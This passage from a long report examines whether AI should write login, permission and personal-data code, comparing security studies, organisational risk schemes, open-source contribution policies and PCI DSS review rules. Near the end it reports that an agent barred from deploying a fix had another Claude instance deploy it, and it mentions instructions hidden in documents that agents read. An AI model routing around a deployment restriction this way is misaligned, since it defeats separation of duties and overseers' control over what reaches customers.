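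More recently, *SWE-chat* (2026) examined code that people produced with agents in their normal work rather than in laboratory tasks. When an agent had written nearly everything, the saved changes introduced scanner-detected vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone, and 3.2 times the rate of changes that people and agents wrote together. These ratios imply that the shared work introduced vulnerabilities at only about 1.2 times the rate of purely human work. People may give agents different tasks, or be less careful when they use them, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the agents. Still, the result gives little support to a rule that forbids any AI involvement.

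People also write insecure code for storing passwords. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which 20 students had to write code to store passwords, and half were told explicitly to store them securely. The researchers noted that understanding the security concepts did not always lead to a secure solution. In another study the paper reviews, years of experience with Java made no significant difference to security. A company that reserves login code for people would presumably assign it to specialists, but none of these comparisons tested specialists against AI.

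### Is AI more likely to make a serious mistake?

The expected-loss example in the first section assumed that having a person write the support-access change would halve the chance of a serious flaw, from 2% to 1%, and so cut the expected loss from $20,000 to $10,000. The comparison with Opus 4.8 shows how uncertain that assumption is:

| If the difference between people and AI matched | Chance of a flaw with a human author | Expected loss |
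|---|---|---|
| High-severity warnings in Python | 0.4% | $4,000 |
| All security warnings, all three languages | 1.5% | $15,000 |
| High-severity warnings in Java | 2% | $20,000 |

The calculation is only illustrative, since a scanner's warning does not always mean a serious flaw and none of those warnings was specifically about permissions. But having a person write the change could remove most of the expected loss or none of it, depending on which result is the best guide.

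The evidence suggests that AI working alone from a short prompt has been somewhat worse than people at writing secure code in general. It doesn't show that AI is worse at authentication or permission checks, because no study here compared AI with people on that code. The gap may also be shrinking. The newest models tested are Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and the GPT-5.6 family, and stronger ones have come out since.

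The case for treating this code differently therefore still rests mainly on how much harm its flaws can do and how easily they go unnoticed. Those are good reasons to spend more on protecting the code, but they don't favour human writing over the alternatives. For login code, a company might gain more by giving an AI agent specific requirements and then testing that the finished site locks accounts, ends idle sessions and doesn't show one customer's invoice to another.

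## Four published schemes for sorting AI-written code by risk

Organisations have to decide which code changes need extra care, even if they can't tell whether people or AI would write safer login code. Four have published their approaches. Dashlane, which makes a password manager, sorts code by who will use it and what data it touches. The US defense department sorts by task, and the state of Maryland sorts by tool. The UK Home Office applies one rule to everything that AI helped to produce.

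### Dashlane: audience and data

Dashlane's scheme covers the whole company, because engineers are no longer the only people there who produce code. A product manager can build a prototype to show a customer, and a support agent can automate part of the job. According to Dashlane's *Beyond the Engineering Team*, these people make the same kinds of decisions as engineers but know less about the risks. The company has four tiers:

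| Tier | What belongs in it | Data it touches | Extra requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploratory | Prototypes and experiments on someone's own computer | No real data | None |
| 2. Internal tool | Scripts and automation that only employees use | Any internal data | Code review by an engineer; automated scans for security flaws, exposed secrets and risky outside packages; an engineer as sponsor recommended |
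| 3. External or shared | Customer-facing scripts, demonstrations and other code that leaves the company | Varies | As tier 2, but with the sponsor compulsory |
| 4. Production | The product itself, infrastructure and public code | Anything | As tier 3, plus the full secure development process and its quality checks |

In every tier, people must review the AI's output and take responsibility for it. They may use only approved tools and must keep passwords and customer data out of their prompts. The tier doesn't depend on who or what wrote the code, so a model could write the login system of a password manager if the code passed the tier 4 checks.

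The scheme probably helps most with small tools. A support agent's script for looking up accounts might otherwise spread through the department before any engineer had read it, but tier 2 requires an engineer's review. All product code is in tier 4, so the scheme doesn't distinguish the code that unlocks a customer's passwords from the code that sets a button's colour. Dashlane's secure development process may well treat them differently, but that would require a second way of sorting changes.

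A project can also move up a tier with very little editing. A tier 1 prototype no longer belongs in tier 1 once someone connects it to real records. Staff assess their own work, so that person has to notice the change. Dashlane plans to build the rules into its tools so that compliance doesn't depend only on goodwill.

### The US defense department: the task

The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, publishes an online playbook on using AI in software development. The department's chief information officer leads the project with support from the research organisation MITRE, according to *AI4SDLC DoD CIO Guidance* (2025). In one chapter, *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, the department asks teams to choose a level of autonomy for each task before an AI system starts on it.

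| Level | What the AI may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Give advice | Decides independently what to do |
| 1 | Draft code or text | Reviews the draft and applies it by hand |
| 2 | Propose a set of edits with a test plan | Approves or rejects the edits |
| 3 | Run commands in a closed-off environment | Monitors the work and can undo it |
| 4 | Open a pull request | Decides whether to merge it |
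| 5 | Merge and deploy | Monitors the system and handles exceptions |

The department recommends levels 1 and 2 for general use. It advises teams whose systems hold anything beyond the least sensitive data to start at level 0 or 1. Level 5 needs an executive's authorization, and the department advises most teams against it. It sets a maximum of level 4 for production deployment and prefers that people direct the process.

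The level is set for each task, so one developer can use level 0 for a delicate rewrite and level 2 for routine tests in the same session. In a companion chapter, the Department of Defense describes a similar split across an organisation, with assistive tools for sensitive code and coordinated agents elsewhere. Level 0 is the closest to having humans write the code, since the AI only gives advice. A team could choose it for every change to login code, but the scheme doesn't require this.

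Under a special instruction in the chapter, a developer who uses AI to complete code in an editor should escalate when the suggestions touch authentication, encryption or "mission-critical paths". The list leaves out permissions and personal data. The meaning of "escalate" is also unclear here. Elsewhere in the chapter, an agent escalates by stopping and handing a decision to a person, but a developer accepting suggestions in an editor is already making the decisions.

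The instruction also applies to the work that a person watches most closely. For teams of agents that turn requirements into code, the department lists different reasons to escalate, such as an agent departing from the approved plan. A person must approve the plan and the outcome, but a change to the login code isn't by itself a reason to stop. This may be an oversight, and a working group is already reviewing the six levels.

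### Maryland: the tool

*AI Governance Card* (Abiola and Maffeo, 2026) sets rules for everyone who develops software for Maryland's executive agencies, including contractors. It ranks AI assistants by how much they can do alone. A tool that suggests a line at a time ranks low in autonomy because the developer constantly checks its work. A chatbot that writes large blocks of code ranks in the middle because somebody has to deliberately copy the code over. An agent that edits files and runs commands ranks highest because it could make unintended changes or leak data.

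Maryland classifies coding assistants as limited risk because people make the final decisions. The risk becomes high if staff let the assistant read sensitive files, let it run commands without explicit approval, or leave on a privacy setting that allows the vendor to train on the data. None of these conditions concerns what the finished code will do.

Maryland also expects AI to write code that will handle sensitive data. Staff must never give an assistant personal information, but if they need code for a sensitive field, they can use a placeholder such as `USER_SSN` in place of a real Social Security number.

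Abiola and Maffeo require developers to fully understand AI-written code and be able to explain it before committing it. They also require peer review and rigorous testing for "significant" AI-written code. They don't define the term, so it's unclear whether it covers a one-number change like the imaginary shop's longer-lasting reset links.

The state does restrict agents. It advises against using Cline for production work and allows Jules only for experiments in a closed-off environment, with the chief information officer's approval. But sorting by product is getting harder. GitHub Copilot is the example of low autonomy when it completes a line, but it also has an agent mode that edits several files, so a developer can change risk level without changing tools.

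### The Home Office: one rule

The Home Office's *SEGAS-00020 Use AI*, written with help from Copilot and last updated in March 2026, requires "suitably qualified and experienced people" to review and approve AI-assisted code before it reaches production. Developers must test the code, hold it to the same security standard as human-written code, and mark it as AI-assisted, for example in the commit description. The department regards AI systems as tools, not team members, so an AI reviewer's approval wouldn't be enough.

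The Home Office has only one rule, so nobody can put a change in the wrong tier. But it leaves teams to decide who is "qualified" to approve which changes, and a person who can safely approve a new button colour may know very little about permissions. Reviewers probably sort the changes anyway, spending longer on those that look dangerous, but they do so privately and by their own standards.

It would be hard to tell from the Home Office's paperwork whether this works. One of its checklists records whether a codebase meets each requirement as "yes", "no" or "N/A", so a single "yes" could cover thousands of changes.

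The UK's Ministry of Justice takes a similar approach in its draft *AI Coding Assistant Strategy* (2026), which rates the risk of AI-generated code introducing vulnerabilities as high in both likelihood and impact. Its safeguards include standard prompts, security scans and a review of all AI-generated code before merging, but it doesn't put any kind of code off limits. The ministry's *Engineering AI Governance Framework* forbids giving personal data to an AI system that the ministry's technical authority hasn't approved. Like Maryland's ban, this rule controls what the AI reads.

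### The example changes under each scheme

Suppose the imaginary shop adopted each scheme in turn, and a developer used AI for all four example changes.

| Change | Dashlane | Defense department levels | Maryland | Home Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add phone numbers to the customer export | Tier 4 in the product; tier 2 as a separate staff script | AI may draft or propose it; **no answer** on personal data | AI may write it without seeing real numbers; **no answer** on whether it needs peer review | A qualified person approves it |
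| Make reset links last longer | Tier 4 | Escalate; **no answer** on who then decides | AI may write it; **no answer** on whether it needs peer review | A qualified person approves it |
| Let support staff open customer accounts | Tier 4 | AI may draft or propose it; **no answer** on permissions | AI may write it; peer review and testing | A qualified person approves it; **no answer** on what qualifies them |
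| Recolour a button | Tier 4 | AI may draft or propose it | AI may write it; probably no peer review | A qualified person approves it |

None of the four schemes requires a person to write all three kinds of code: code that touches personal data, authentication and permissions. Dashlane's scheme doesn't consider whether a person or AI wrote the code, and the defense department's usual levels let AI draft the change. Maryland explains how to get AI to write code for sensitive fields, and the Home Office regulates AI-assisted code but doesn't reserve any code for people to write.

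The four schemes require more at the review stage. Dashlane and the Home Office require human review of every change in the table, and the defense department has a person review each draft or proposal. Maryland requires the developer to review every suggestion, but a second person must review the code only if it is significant. The defense department is the clearest on deployment, requiring a person to authorize production changes. The Home Office requires approval before production but, like Dashlane and Maryland, doesn't specify who starts the release.

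Support access is the most dangerous of the four changes, but only Maryland clearly treats it more strictly than the button, and it does so because support access takes more code. The defense department singles out the reset link instead. That is a reasonable concern, but a flaw in support access could do far more harm.

Dashlane's scheme treats the customer export differently depending on how the shop builds it. If the export is part of the product, it goes through Dashlane's full secure development process. If a support agent writes a separate script to produce the same file, the script looks like a tier 2 internal tool, for which a sponsor is optional. Dashlane might not accept that classification, because it isn't clear whether "internal data" includes customer records.

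### Looking for an actual ban

Among named organisations, the US Department of Defense comes closest to a ban. In another chapter of its playbook, *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation*, the department advises that AI should "generally not" write or modify authentication and authorization code, because mistakes there can compromise a whole system. AI must not generate or change any encryption code. It may still review code that people have written in these areas, which reverses the usual arrangement where AI writes and a person checks.

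The list covers authentication and permissions but not personal data, the third kind of code in the human-only rule. The department does forbid staff to put controlled or classified information into commercial AI tools. The word "generally" also allows exceptions. A stray note in the middle of the list labels the chapter a draft that readers shouldn't pass on, but the Department of War lists the chapter as available on the playbook's home page.

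Three of the department's examples of good prompts go against the chapter's own advice, because they are for authentication code. One is for "a Python login function using JWT and RBAC", which are common methods for login tokens and permissions. Another is for a Java login method. The third is for a function that hashes passwords with SHA-256, which is too fast for the purpose, so a developer who copied that prompt would get weak password storage.

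The examples may be left over from an earlier version, but they suggest that a ban would be hard to follow. Login code is such an ordinary programming task that even a document advising against using AI for it used it as an example.

The playbook is guidance, while the Department of War's formal policy is *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect in September. The instruction's section on AI in software development includes human responsibility and the security validation of AI-generated code.

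Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, may ban AI-generated code in some parts of its business. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote in September 2025 that AI generated about 40% of the company's daily code, but that "not all areas of the business can use AI-generated code", according to The Block's *Brian Armstrong says about 40% of Coinbase's daily code is AI-generated* (2025). Armstrong didn't name the areas in the quoted post. Bankless' *Brian Armstrong Says 40% of Coinbase's Daily Code Is AI-Generated* adds that the company tracks bug risk and the sensitivity of each repository. Neither report establishes that people write Coinbase's login code.

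The only explicit ban on AI in all three areas comes from an unverifiable online discussion. In *We Finally Implemented AI Coding Governance*, a poster others call Keisha describes a policy at an unnamed education company. AI may not write code in the red zone, which includes authentication, authorization and the processing of personal data. Senior engineers write that code, and it gets a security review. AI may write yellow-zone code with extra review, and green-zone code, such as documentation and tests, with only the usual checks. A second poster, Luis, describes a similar "zero AI" tier at an unnamed financial company.

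Neither poster gives a full name or an employer, so the discussion is very weak evidence that any company works this way. Keisha's claim that security vulnerabilities fell by 40% is no stronger as evidence, and the company reportedly changed its training, tools and reviews during the same period, which could also explain a drop. The posts are more useful as a worked example, because the problems they describe would arise anywhere.

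One problem is that the red and yellow zones overlap. Red includes "student data handling", while yellow includes "business logic involving student data". A function that decides which teachers can see a pupil's grades fits both descriptions, so it is unclear whether AI may write it.

Another problem is that developers may hide their use of AI. Keisha's company first tried to ban AI tools altogether, but people kept using them and stopped talking about it. A ban limited to red code might meet less resistance, since developers could use AI for the rest of their work, but they could still hide its use in red code because finished code rarely shows who wrote it. Luis says his company's software blocks changes to protected files if they show "AI patterns", which he doesn't explain. It also asks developers to confirm that they haven't used AI, but they could lie.

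MentorCruise, a mentoring marketplace with a team of five, offers an alternative that is easier to check. *The AI Usage Policy for Engineering Teams*, by its founder, Monn, provides a template that sorts changes by "blast radius", meaning what breaks if the change is wrong. The top tier includes login code, permissions and personal data, along with payments, data deletion and several other things. AI may write any of this code, but someone from a list of named reviewers must approve the change, and the pull request must include a note of what they verified and how.

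Monn prefers named people to a job title because a senior engineer may never have worked on the login system. The note is also a good idea, and for the support-access change it might record that the reviewer signed in as a support agent and tried to open an administrator's account. But Monn published the document as a template for other teams, and it isn't evidence that MentorCruise or anyone else has followed it successfully.

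Defra's second reviewer and OWASP's hand-written security tests also add human work, but neither measure requires a person to write the code itself. Some open-source projects have rules about who writes the code, but those rules cover contributions in general.

### What each ground catches and misses

The schemes use five grounds for sorting changes, counting the code areas that Monn and the two forum posters list.

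| Ground | What it catches | What it misses | How easily staff can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The customer export; a new table of email addresses | The reset-link change, which alters no personal data | Hard, because they need to know what passes through the code |
| Audience | A private script that is about to reach customers | Every difference between changes to the same product | Easy, until more people start using the tool |
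| Task | A deployment that an agent might otherwise start alone | A permission change inside an ordinary feature | Fairly easy, but the person in a hurry often chooses the level |
| Tool | An agent that edits files nobody asked it to touch | A dangerous change that someone types by hand | Very easy, except where one product has several modes |
| Code area | An edit to the login or permission code | A missing check; single lines scattered elsewhere | Easy if software matches file names, harder otherwise |

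Monn argues that sorting by tool is a mistake, since the same model can write a comment and a database migration. The invented example in the first section supports this. The support-access change and the button differed only in the harm a flaw would do, and that difference made the expected loss $20,000 for the first and $10 for the second.

Even if an unreliable agent recolours the button, a flaw is certain, and every check is certain to miss it, the expected loss rises only to the full $2,000 of harm, a tenth of the figure for support access. Yet Maryland's ranking would rate the agent's button change as high autonomy and a support-access change written with line-by-line suggestions as low autonomy.

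The calculation assumes that the agent changes only the button. If it also removes a permission check from the same page, the harm could reach millions. This risk is a good reason to limit which files an agent can edit and which commands it can run, whatever the task, but a weaker reason to relax the rules for someone who writes permission code with a simpler tool or none.

Data and code area are better guides to harm, and each catches changes the other misses. Sorting by code area would flag the longer-lasting reset link, which changes no personal data, while sorting by data would have flagged Moltbook's owners table, where the permission code was missing. A team that sorted by both and applied the stricter result to each change would catch every covered change among the four examples without flagging the button.

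Staff would still have to classify each change correctly. Luis describes engineers who called code "just a utility function" when the payment system relied on it, or an internal tool when it read live financial data. The account is unverified but plausible, because people tend to describe code by what they meant it to do. The shop's debugging line is a similar case. Monn and Luis both recommend choosing the stricter tier when in doubt, but that doesn't help when someone misclassifies a change with confidence.

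Software can do some of the sorting by checking which files a change touches, but scattered permission checks create extra work for reviewers. If the shop's code resembled the Java systems that Hermann and colleagues studied, and the shop listed every file with access-control code, the named reviewers would have to review changes to roughly one file in seven, including edits unrelated to permissions.

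How much this sorting matters also depends on how a team develops and deploys its code. The UK's Government Digital Service advises that the closer a team's development and deployment systems are to good practice, the less it needs to worry about AI coding assistants, according to Computer Weekly. The service warns of unacceptable risks where a team develops, maintains and deploys a live service from a single environment. In that setup, a wrongly classified change could reach customers before anyone else had seen it.

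The biggest constraint may be the shortage of suitable reviewers. Monn expects many teams to find only one person qualified to approve changes to their login code. The template also forbids people from being the only reviewer of their own top-tier changes, so these teams would have nobody to approve that person's own changes to the login code.

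## Authelia and other open-source projects that regulate who writes the code

Some open-source projects have rules on who may write the code. Anyone can send these projects a change, so they have had to say publicly what they will accept. Authelia makes a login and access-control server that people put in front of their own web applications, so nearly all its code handles authentication or authorization. The project accepts AI-written code, although it has as much reason as any to insist on human authors.

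### Authelia's conditions

Authelia's *Artificial Intelligence*, a policy last updated in May 2026, makes the person who submits AI-generated content fully responsible for it. If an AI tool helped create the code, the contributor must disclose this in the first line of the pull request and explain how and where they used it. They must also review the change before submitting it, fully understand it and get all the tests to pass. Maintainers, who run the project and decide what goes in, may immediately reject a change that its contributor can't explain.

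Authelia doesn't accept large changes produced solely by AI. It also keeps AI out of conversations between people, including emails, bug reports and answers to reviewers' questions. Contributors may use AI to translate their messages into English, but they must include the text they gave it. Authelia uses an AI review tool, CodeRabbit, but advises contributors not to accept its suggestions blindly.

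The project handles breaches under its code of conduct and expects people to take the criticism gracefully. It is much harsher on anyone who deliberately hides their use of AI, and warns that it may treat this as a malicious act.

The policy doesn't define a large change, and size is a poor guide to which code needs a human author. If the imaginary shop adopted the policy, AI could write the whole reset-link change, because it alters only one number. Support access would probably need more code, so a person might have to write some of it, but not necessarily the permission check.

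Authelia's first reason for the policy is security. It cites studies in which more than 40% of AI-generated code had significant vulnerabilities, though reported rates vary widely with the model, the task and how researchers count flaws. Authelia concludes only that its reviewers need to know when AI was involved, although the figure could also support a ban. Its legal reasons are that many countries may not recognise copyright in AI output and that someone else might own the code. Its maintainers also want to be sure they are dealing with a human when they raise concerns about a change.

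### The bans are mostly about copyright

Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, has one of the broadest bans. In April 2024 its council voted to forbid any contribution created with the help of AI language tools (*Project:Council/AI policy*, 2024), citing copyright, ethics and quality. The ban still stood a year later. Gentoo may still distribute programs whose own developers used AI, so the ban doesn't keep AI-written code off its users' computers.

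NetBSD, another operating system, presumes that AI-generated code is "tainted". According to Hackaday's *NetBSD bans AI generated code from commits* (2024), the project added AI to an existing rule about code that the contributor didn't write. The project was concerned that a model might reproduce code under a licence incompatible with NetBSD's.

QEMU lets one computer run software built for another. In late August 2026, QEMU's *Code provenance* still said the project would decline any change known or suspected to include or derive from AI-generated content. Contributors may use AI for research or debugging if none of its output ends up in the contribution. QEMU rejects AI-generated content because contributors must sign the Developer's Certificate of Origin, which states that they have the legal right to submit the code, and the project doesn't see how anyone can be sure they have that right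 when a model wrote it.

In May 2026, the QEMU developer Paolo Bonzini proposed relaxing the ban, noting that projects accepting AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble so far (*docs/devel: relax policy on AI-generated contributions*, 2026). The proposal would let AI write tests, documentation, mechanical edits and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, because QEMU could easily remove these if a copyright problem appeared. AI-written core code would still need a maintainer's agreement in advance. Bonzini also supported limits because AI reduces the work of writing a change but not of reviewing it.

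A rule designed for security would differ from these projects' rules. It wouldn't exempt short changes, since a permission check can be a single line, and it might require people to write the tests, as OWASP recommends for login code.

Another QEMU developer, Peter Maydell, pointed out that the two reasons for the limits call for different exceptions. A maintainer can reasonably volunteer to review an AI-written change if the concern is workload, but one maintainer shouldn't be able to waive the rule if the concern is copyright, because the whole project bears that risk. A third developer, Michael Tsirkin, suggested that a maintainer could judge when code was too specific to QEMU to have been copied. Maydell's argument applies even more strongly to login code, because the people harmed by a flaw are customers who have no say in the exception.

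These bans only weakly support a human-only rule for sensitive code. QEMU's main objection to AI is legal, so a court ruling could remove it without making AI-written login code any safer. Of these policies, only Authelia's clearly gives insecure AI code as a reason, although Gentoo's concern about quality may include it.

### Linux accepts AI code if a person signs for it

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, accepts AI-written code in any area. Its *AI Coding Assistants* document requires the person submitting a change to review all the AI-generated code, check its licensing and take full responsibility for it. Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the right to submit the code.

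The kernel project restricts AI assistants mainly because of legal responsibility and workload. An assistant that finds a bug must try to demonstrate it, then write and check a fix, because maintainers have wasted time on unverified reports. It must leave the result for a person to review and may never send anything itself.

In September the Linux kernel document also included a request for an "Assisted-by" label on changes made with AI. The label had relied on an honour system from the start. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, the developer who pushed for written guidance, promised to document the rules but did not commit to enforcing them. In October maintainers agreed to drop the label, and it is no longer in the document.

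### Finished code rarely proves who wrote it

Suppose a developer at the imaginary shop changes the lifetime of a reset link from 1 hour to 24. The code is the same whether the developer or a model chose the number, so no detector could tell which of them did.

Longer changes can contain clues that AI wrote them, such as an unusual style or comments that explain the obvious, but these don't prove it. In the mailing-list thread *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Stoakes (2026) describes confronting a kernel contributor over what looked like overwhelming evidence of careless AI use. Other developers disagreed with the response, and the argument became long and draining. Vlastimil Babka, another maintainer in the thread, wrote that contributors can deny using AI and that "there is no definite proof".

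The policies of Authelia, QEMU and the Linux kernel don't name a tool for detecting AI-written code. Even a fairly accurate detector could wrongly flag many contributors. Suppose a project bans AI and receives 1,000 changes, of which 50 break the ban. A detector that catches 90% of AI-written changes and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones would flag 45 of the 50, along with about 48 of the 950 human-written changes, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever most people follow the rule.

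Retyping or editing the code makes detection harder still, and the policies treat it differently:

| How the developer works | Gentoo | QEMU | Authelia | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retypes an AI-written function with new variable names | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if disclosed | Allowed if a person signs for it |
| Accepts one line from an AI autocomplete tool | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if disclosed | Allowed if a person signs for it |
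| Asks AI to explain a login protocol, then writes the code alone | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Allowed; unclear whether to disclose | Allowed if a person signs for it |

Retyping doesn't remove the legal risk either, since a copied function can still infringe copyright after someone renames its variables.

Some projects exempt small uses of AI from disclosure. Drupal, which makes software for building websites, doesn't ask contributors to disclose ordinary single-line autocomplete. That is sensible for most code, but it means a developer could accept a one-line permission check from an AI tool without having to disclose it.

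### What happened to the kernel's labels

A disclosure label works only if contributors know about the rule and are willing to admit using AI. By the seventh test release of Linux 7.3, 1,884 of 18,533 changes (about 10%) carried the label, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors now use AI.

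The 10% is the share of changes labelled as AI-assisted, and the 90% is a guess at the share of contributors who use AI, so the gap between them doesn't measure undisclosed use. A contributor who uses AI might use it for only one change in ten. But if AI helped with even half of the changes, about four in five of those had no label.

Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, reported in July that some labels were missing because at least one maintainer was removing them before accepting changes (Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*). Some contributors had never read the rule, and others left the label off deliberately, partly because they feared a backlash.

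Babka argued that labelling penalises honest people, who may face tougher questions than those who say nothing. Laurent Pinchart replied that kernel development depends on trust, so people who hide their AI use can expect maintainers to be stricter with them afterwards. That may deter a regular contributor with a reputation to protect, but only if there is a reasonable chance of getting caught.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, defended the label in July as already helpful for many changes. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that he later supported its removal. Another developer in that discussion said the label helped in deciding how to review a change.

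The original label also named the model. Corbet recalled that this was meant to help developers find the affected code if a court ruled against a particular model, or if a model proved prone to a certain kind of security flaw. Kernel developers later shortened the label to "LLM", for large language model, partly because they disliked giving AI companies free advertising. The shorter label didn't identify the model, so developers could no longer use it to find the code in either case.

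Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a change, and they suggested that contributors explain this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes. Reviewers see a cover letter, like Authelia's note in the pull request, when the information matters most. It is less convenient for someone investigating a security flaw years later, who would have to look outside the code's history.

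There is also a copyright argument for keeping permanent labels. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post, argues that if nobody can tell which parts of the kernel are AI-generated, nobody will be able to enforce its licence in the United States. That probably goes too far, since people wrote much of the kernel before AI coding tools existed, but it is still a reason to record authorship, regardless of whether the code is safe.

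A company can control whether its developers write code with AI more closely than an open-source project can, because it can decide which AI tools run on its computers and keep records of their use. But a developer could still ask a chatbot on a personal phone and type out the answer.

### Does a person have to write code to understand it?

The best argument for having people write the code is that it forces them to make decisions. Someone writing the shop's support-access feature has to decide which accounts staff may open, whether that includes administrators' accounts and when the access ends. Someone reading finished code can follow every line without realising that the model made those decisions or overlooked one. If a customer's account is later misused, the person who wrote the check is more likely than a reviewer to remember why it works as it does.

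Bonzini warns in his proposal that reviewers can't assume the submitter of AI-written code has thought through every line. They could never be certain of that with human authors either, since people copy code they don't understand, but writing code by hand took some effort, which gave reviewers some evidence that the author had thought about it.

One argument against restricting AI tools is that a project can instead require developers to understand the code they submit. GeoServer, which makes software for publishing map data, tells people not to submit code they can't explain. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, takes the same view and mocked the idea of restricting tools by suggesting that developers should also give up compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions a computer can run. The comparison isn't very good, because a compiler follows the developer's source code,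 while an AI model given a short request has to fill in decisions the developer never made.

Requiring contributors to explain their code themselves is a better answer. DokuWiki's *AI Policy* requires them to explain it in their own words and answer questions without copying from AI. Authelia's ban on AI in conversations with reviewers has a similar effect. Both rules are as hard to enforce in written discussions as a ban on AI-written code, because a contributor can paste the reviewer's question into a chatbot. A company has the easier option of asking the developer to explain the change in person.

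Even experts' work needs checking. Few people know the kernel better than Torvalds. In October, he submitted ten changes to speed up how it reads files, as Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written the code and tests under his direction. Other developers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. People also write race conditions by hand, so he might have introduced the same fault if he had written the code himself.

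An experiment could test whether writing code by hand adds anything beyond studying code written by AI. Researchers could ask developers to add support access to a realistic application within the same time limit. One randomly chosen group would write the code by hand, and the other would have AI write it and then study it until they could explain it to an examiner. A month later, without AI, both groups would answer new questions about the code, look for a planted permission flaw and make a small change. The researchers would also attack the original versions.

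If the groups did equally well, the company could let AI write the code and require developers to explain it. If the second group passed the examination but missed more flaws later, being able to explain the code would be a poor substitute for having written it. The time limit matters because developers who save an hour by using AI may not spend that hour studying the result.

The kernel project expects all contributors to understand their changes, however they make them, so it could have provided some evidence from real work. Researchers could compare how often developers later had to fix changes labelled as AI-assisted and unlabelled changes. But the unlabelled group includes an unknown number of AI-assisted changes, which could hide a real difference between the two.

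## The payment card standard's rule on who may review code

Companies that store, process or transmit card data agree, in their contracts with banks and card companies, to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS. The standard includes rules on who may review code and how changes reach the live system. Open-source projects mostly have to trust contributors to follow their rules on AI, but PCI DSS assessors examine records of past changes and interview staff to check that the reviews happened. Many smaller businesses, however, assess themselves.

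### Card data brings in the whole system

The rules on code review apply to software that a company writes or commissions for its own use, if the software runs on a system that handles card data or connects to one that does. They apply no matter who or what wrote the code, so AI-written code needs review too.

If the imaginary shop processes card payments on its own servers, every change to the software on those servers needs review, even recolouring the button. Staff don't have to decide which changes are sensitive, but the colour change gets the same formal review as a change to support access.

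If the shop instead sends customers to a payment company's site and never handles card numbers, much of its code may fall outside the standard. Adding phone numbers to the customer export might then need no review, even though the file would contain just as many of them. The rule protects card data rather than personal data in general, so Moltbook's exposed email addresses and private messages wouldn't have triggered it.

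### What counts as a review

Under requirement 6.2.3, a company must review its code against secure coding guidelines, look for vulnerabilities and correct what it finds before releasing the code. The council suggests that reviewers also look for hidden features such as backdoors and check that sensitive data can't end up in logs, as it does in the shop's debugging example.

People or programs may do the review, or both together. If people do it, requirement 6.2.3.1 adds three conditions:

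| Condition | Automated review only | Manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Takes place before release, with problems corrected | Required | Required |
| Reviewer is not the original author | Not mentioned | Required |
| Reviewer knows how to review code and write it securely | Not mentioned | Required |
| Management reviews and approves the change | Not part of this rule | Required |

"Management" can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code. A manual review therefore seems to need three people, which is a lot for a small change such as extending how long a reset link lasts from 1 hour to 24.

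These conditions don't apply to a company that relies entirely on automated review, though a separate rule on change control still requires the change to be authorized. The exception made sense when automated review meant a scanner, because scanners didn't write the code they checked.

Earlier versions of the standard didn't make this distinction as clearly. KirkpatrickPrice's *PCI Requirement 6.3.2*, an assessor's guide to the old rule, lists an independent and knowledgeable reviewer as part of the review process in general. *Code Reviews*, from another assessor, SecurityMetrics, was updated in November 2026 but still cites the old requirement number and says someone other than the author must review the code, "manually or automatically". A company that follows this advice may do more than the current text requires.

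Stanford University's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews Policy* also stays close to the old wording. The university's payment compliance team must ensure that people other than the author review each code change, that those people know secure coding, and that management approves the results before release. Stanford applies these conditions to every review, so its written policy is stricter than the current standard.

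But the policy ends by allowing staff to do all of this manually or automatically. A program doesn't seem to qualify as an individual other than the author, or as management. This contradiction hardly mattered when the automated reviewers were scanners, but Stanford would have to resolve it before relying on an AI reviewer. The policy also doesn't explain how reviewers show that they know enough, although separate university procedures may cover this.

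### Keeping development apart from the live system

A review achieves little if the code's author can release a different version afterwards. Requirement 6.5.3 makes companies separate their development and testing systems from the live system and enforce the separation with access controls. Requirement 6.5.4 makes them separate roles between these systems as well, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. The PCI Security Standards Council explains that two people would then have to collude to hide something.

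A small company that can't divide the jobs may use other controls. In the council's example, one person has an administrator's account for development and a separate account with fewer privileges on the live system.

Coding agents make this separation easier to lose. A company could give a single agent the credentials for both systems. It could also use one agent to develop and another to deploy, but if the same developer instructs both, that developer controls the whole route to customers. Two agents can also work around the separation without any person planning it. At Anthropic, an agent that was not allowed to deploy a fix asked another Claude instance to do it.

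The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, which is non-binding guidance, advises companies to give each AI system its own limited credentials, which they can track and revoke, and to plan for the possibility that an AI system becomes a "malicious insider". In *PCI DSS and the AI Agent Era*, Alejandro Revilla, who founded the payment software project jPOS, recommends more human control, with a person confirming every action that modifies production data. The reason is that an attacker can hide instructions in the messages and documents that an agent reads, so even a well-behaved agent might do something harmful.

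### Is the person who wrote the prompt an independent reviewer?

The review rule is older than the current version of the standard. The PCI Security Standards Council published version 4.0 in March 2022, according to *Preparing for PCI DSS v5.0*, a guide by the security consultancy Tevora. ChatGPT came out several months later. The council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1* says the 2024 revision neither added nor deleted requirements. The phrase "originating code author" therefore dates from a time when the author was almost always a person.

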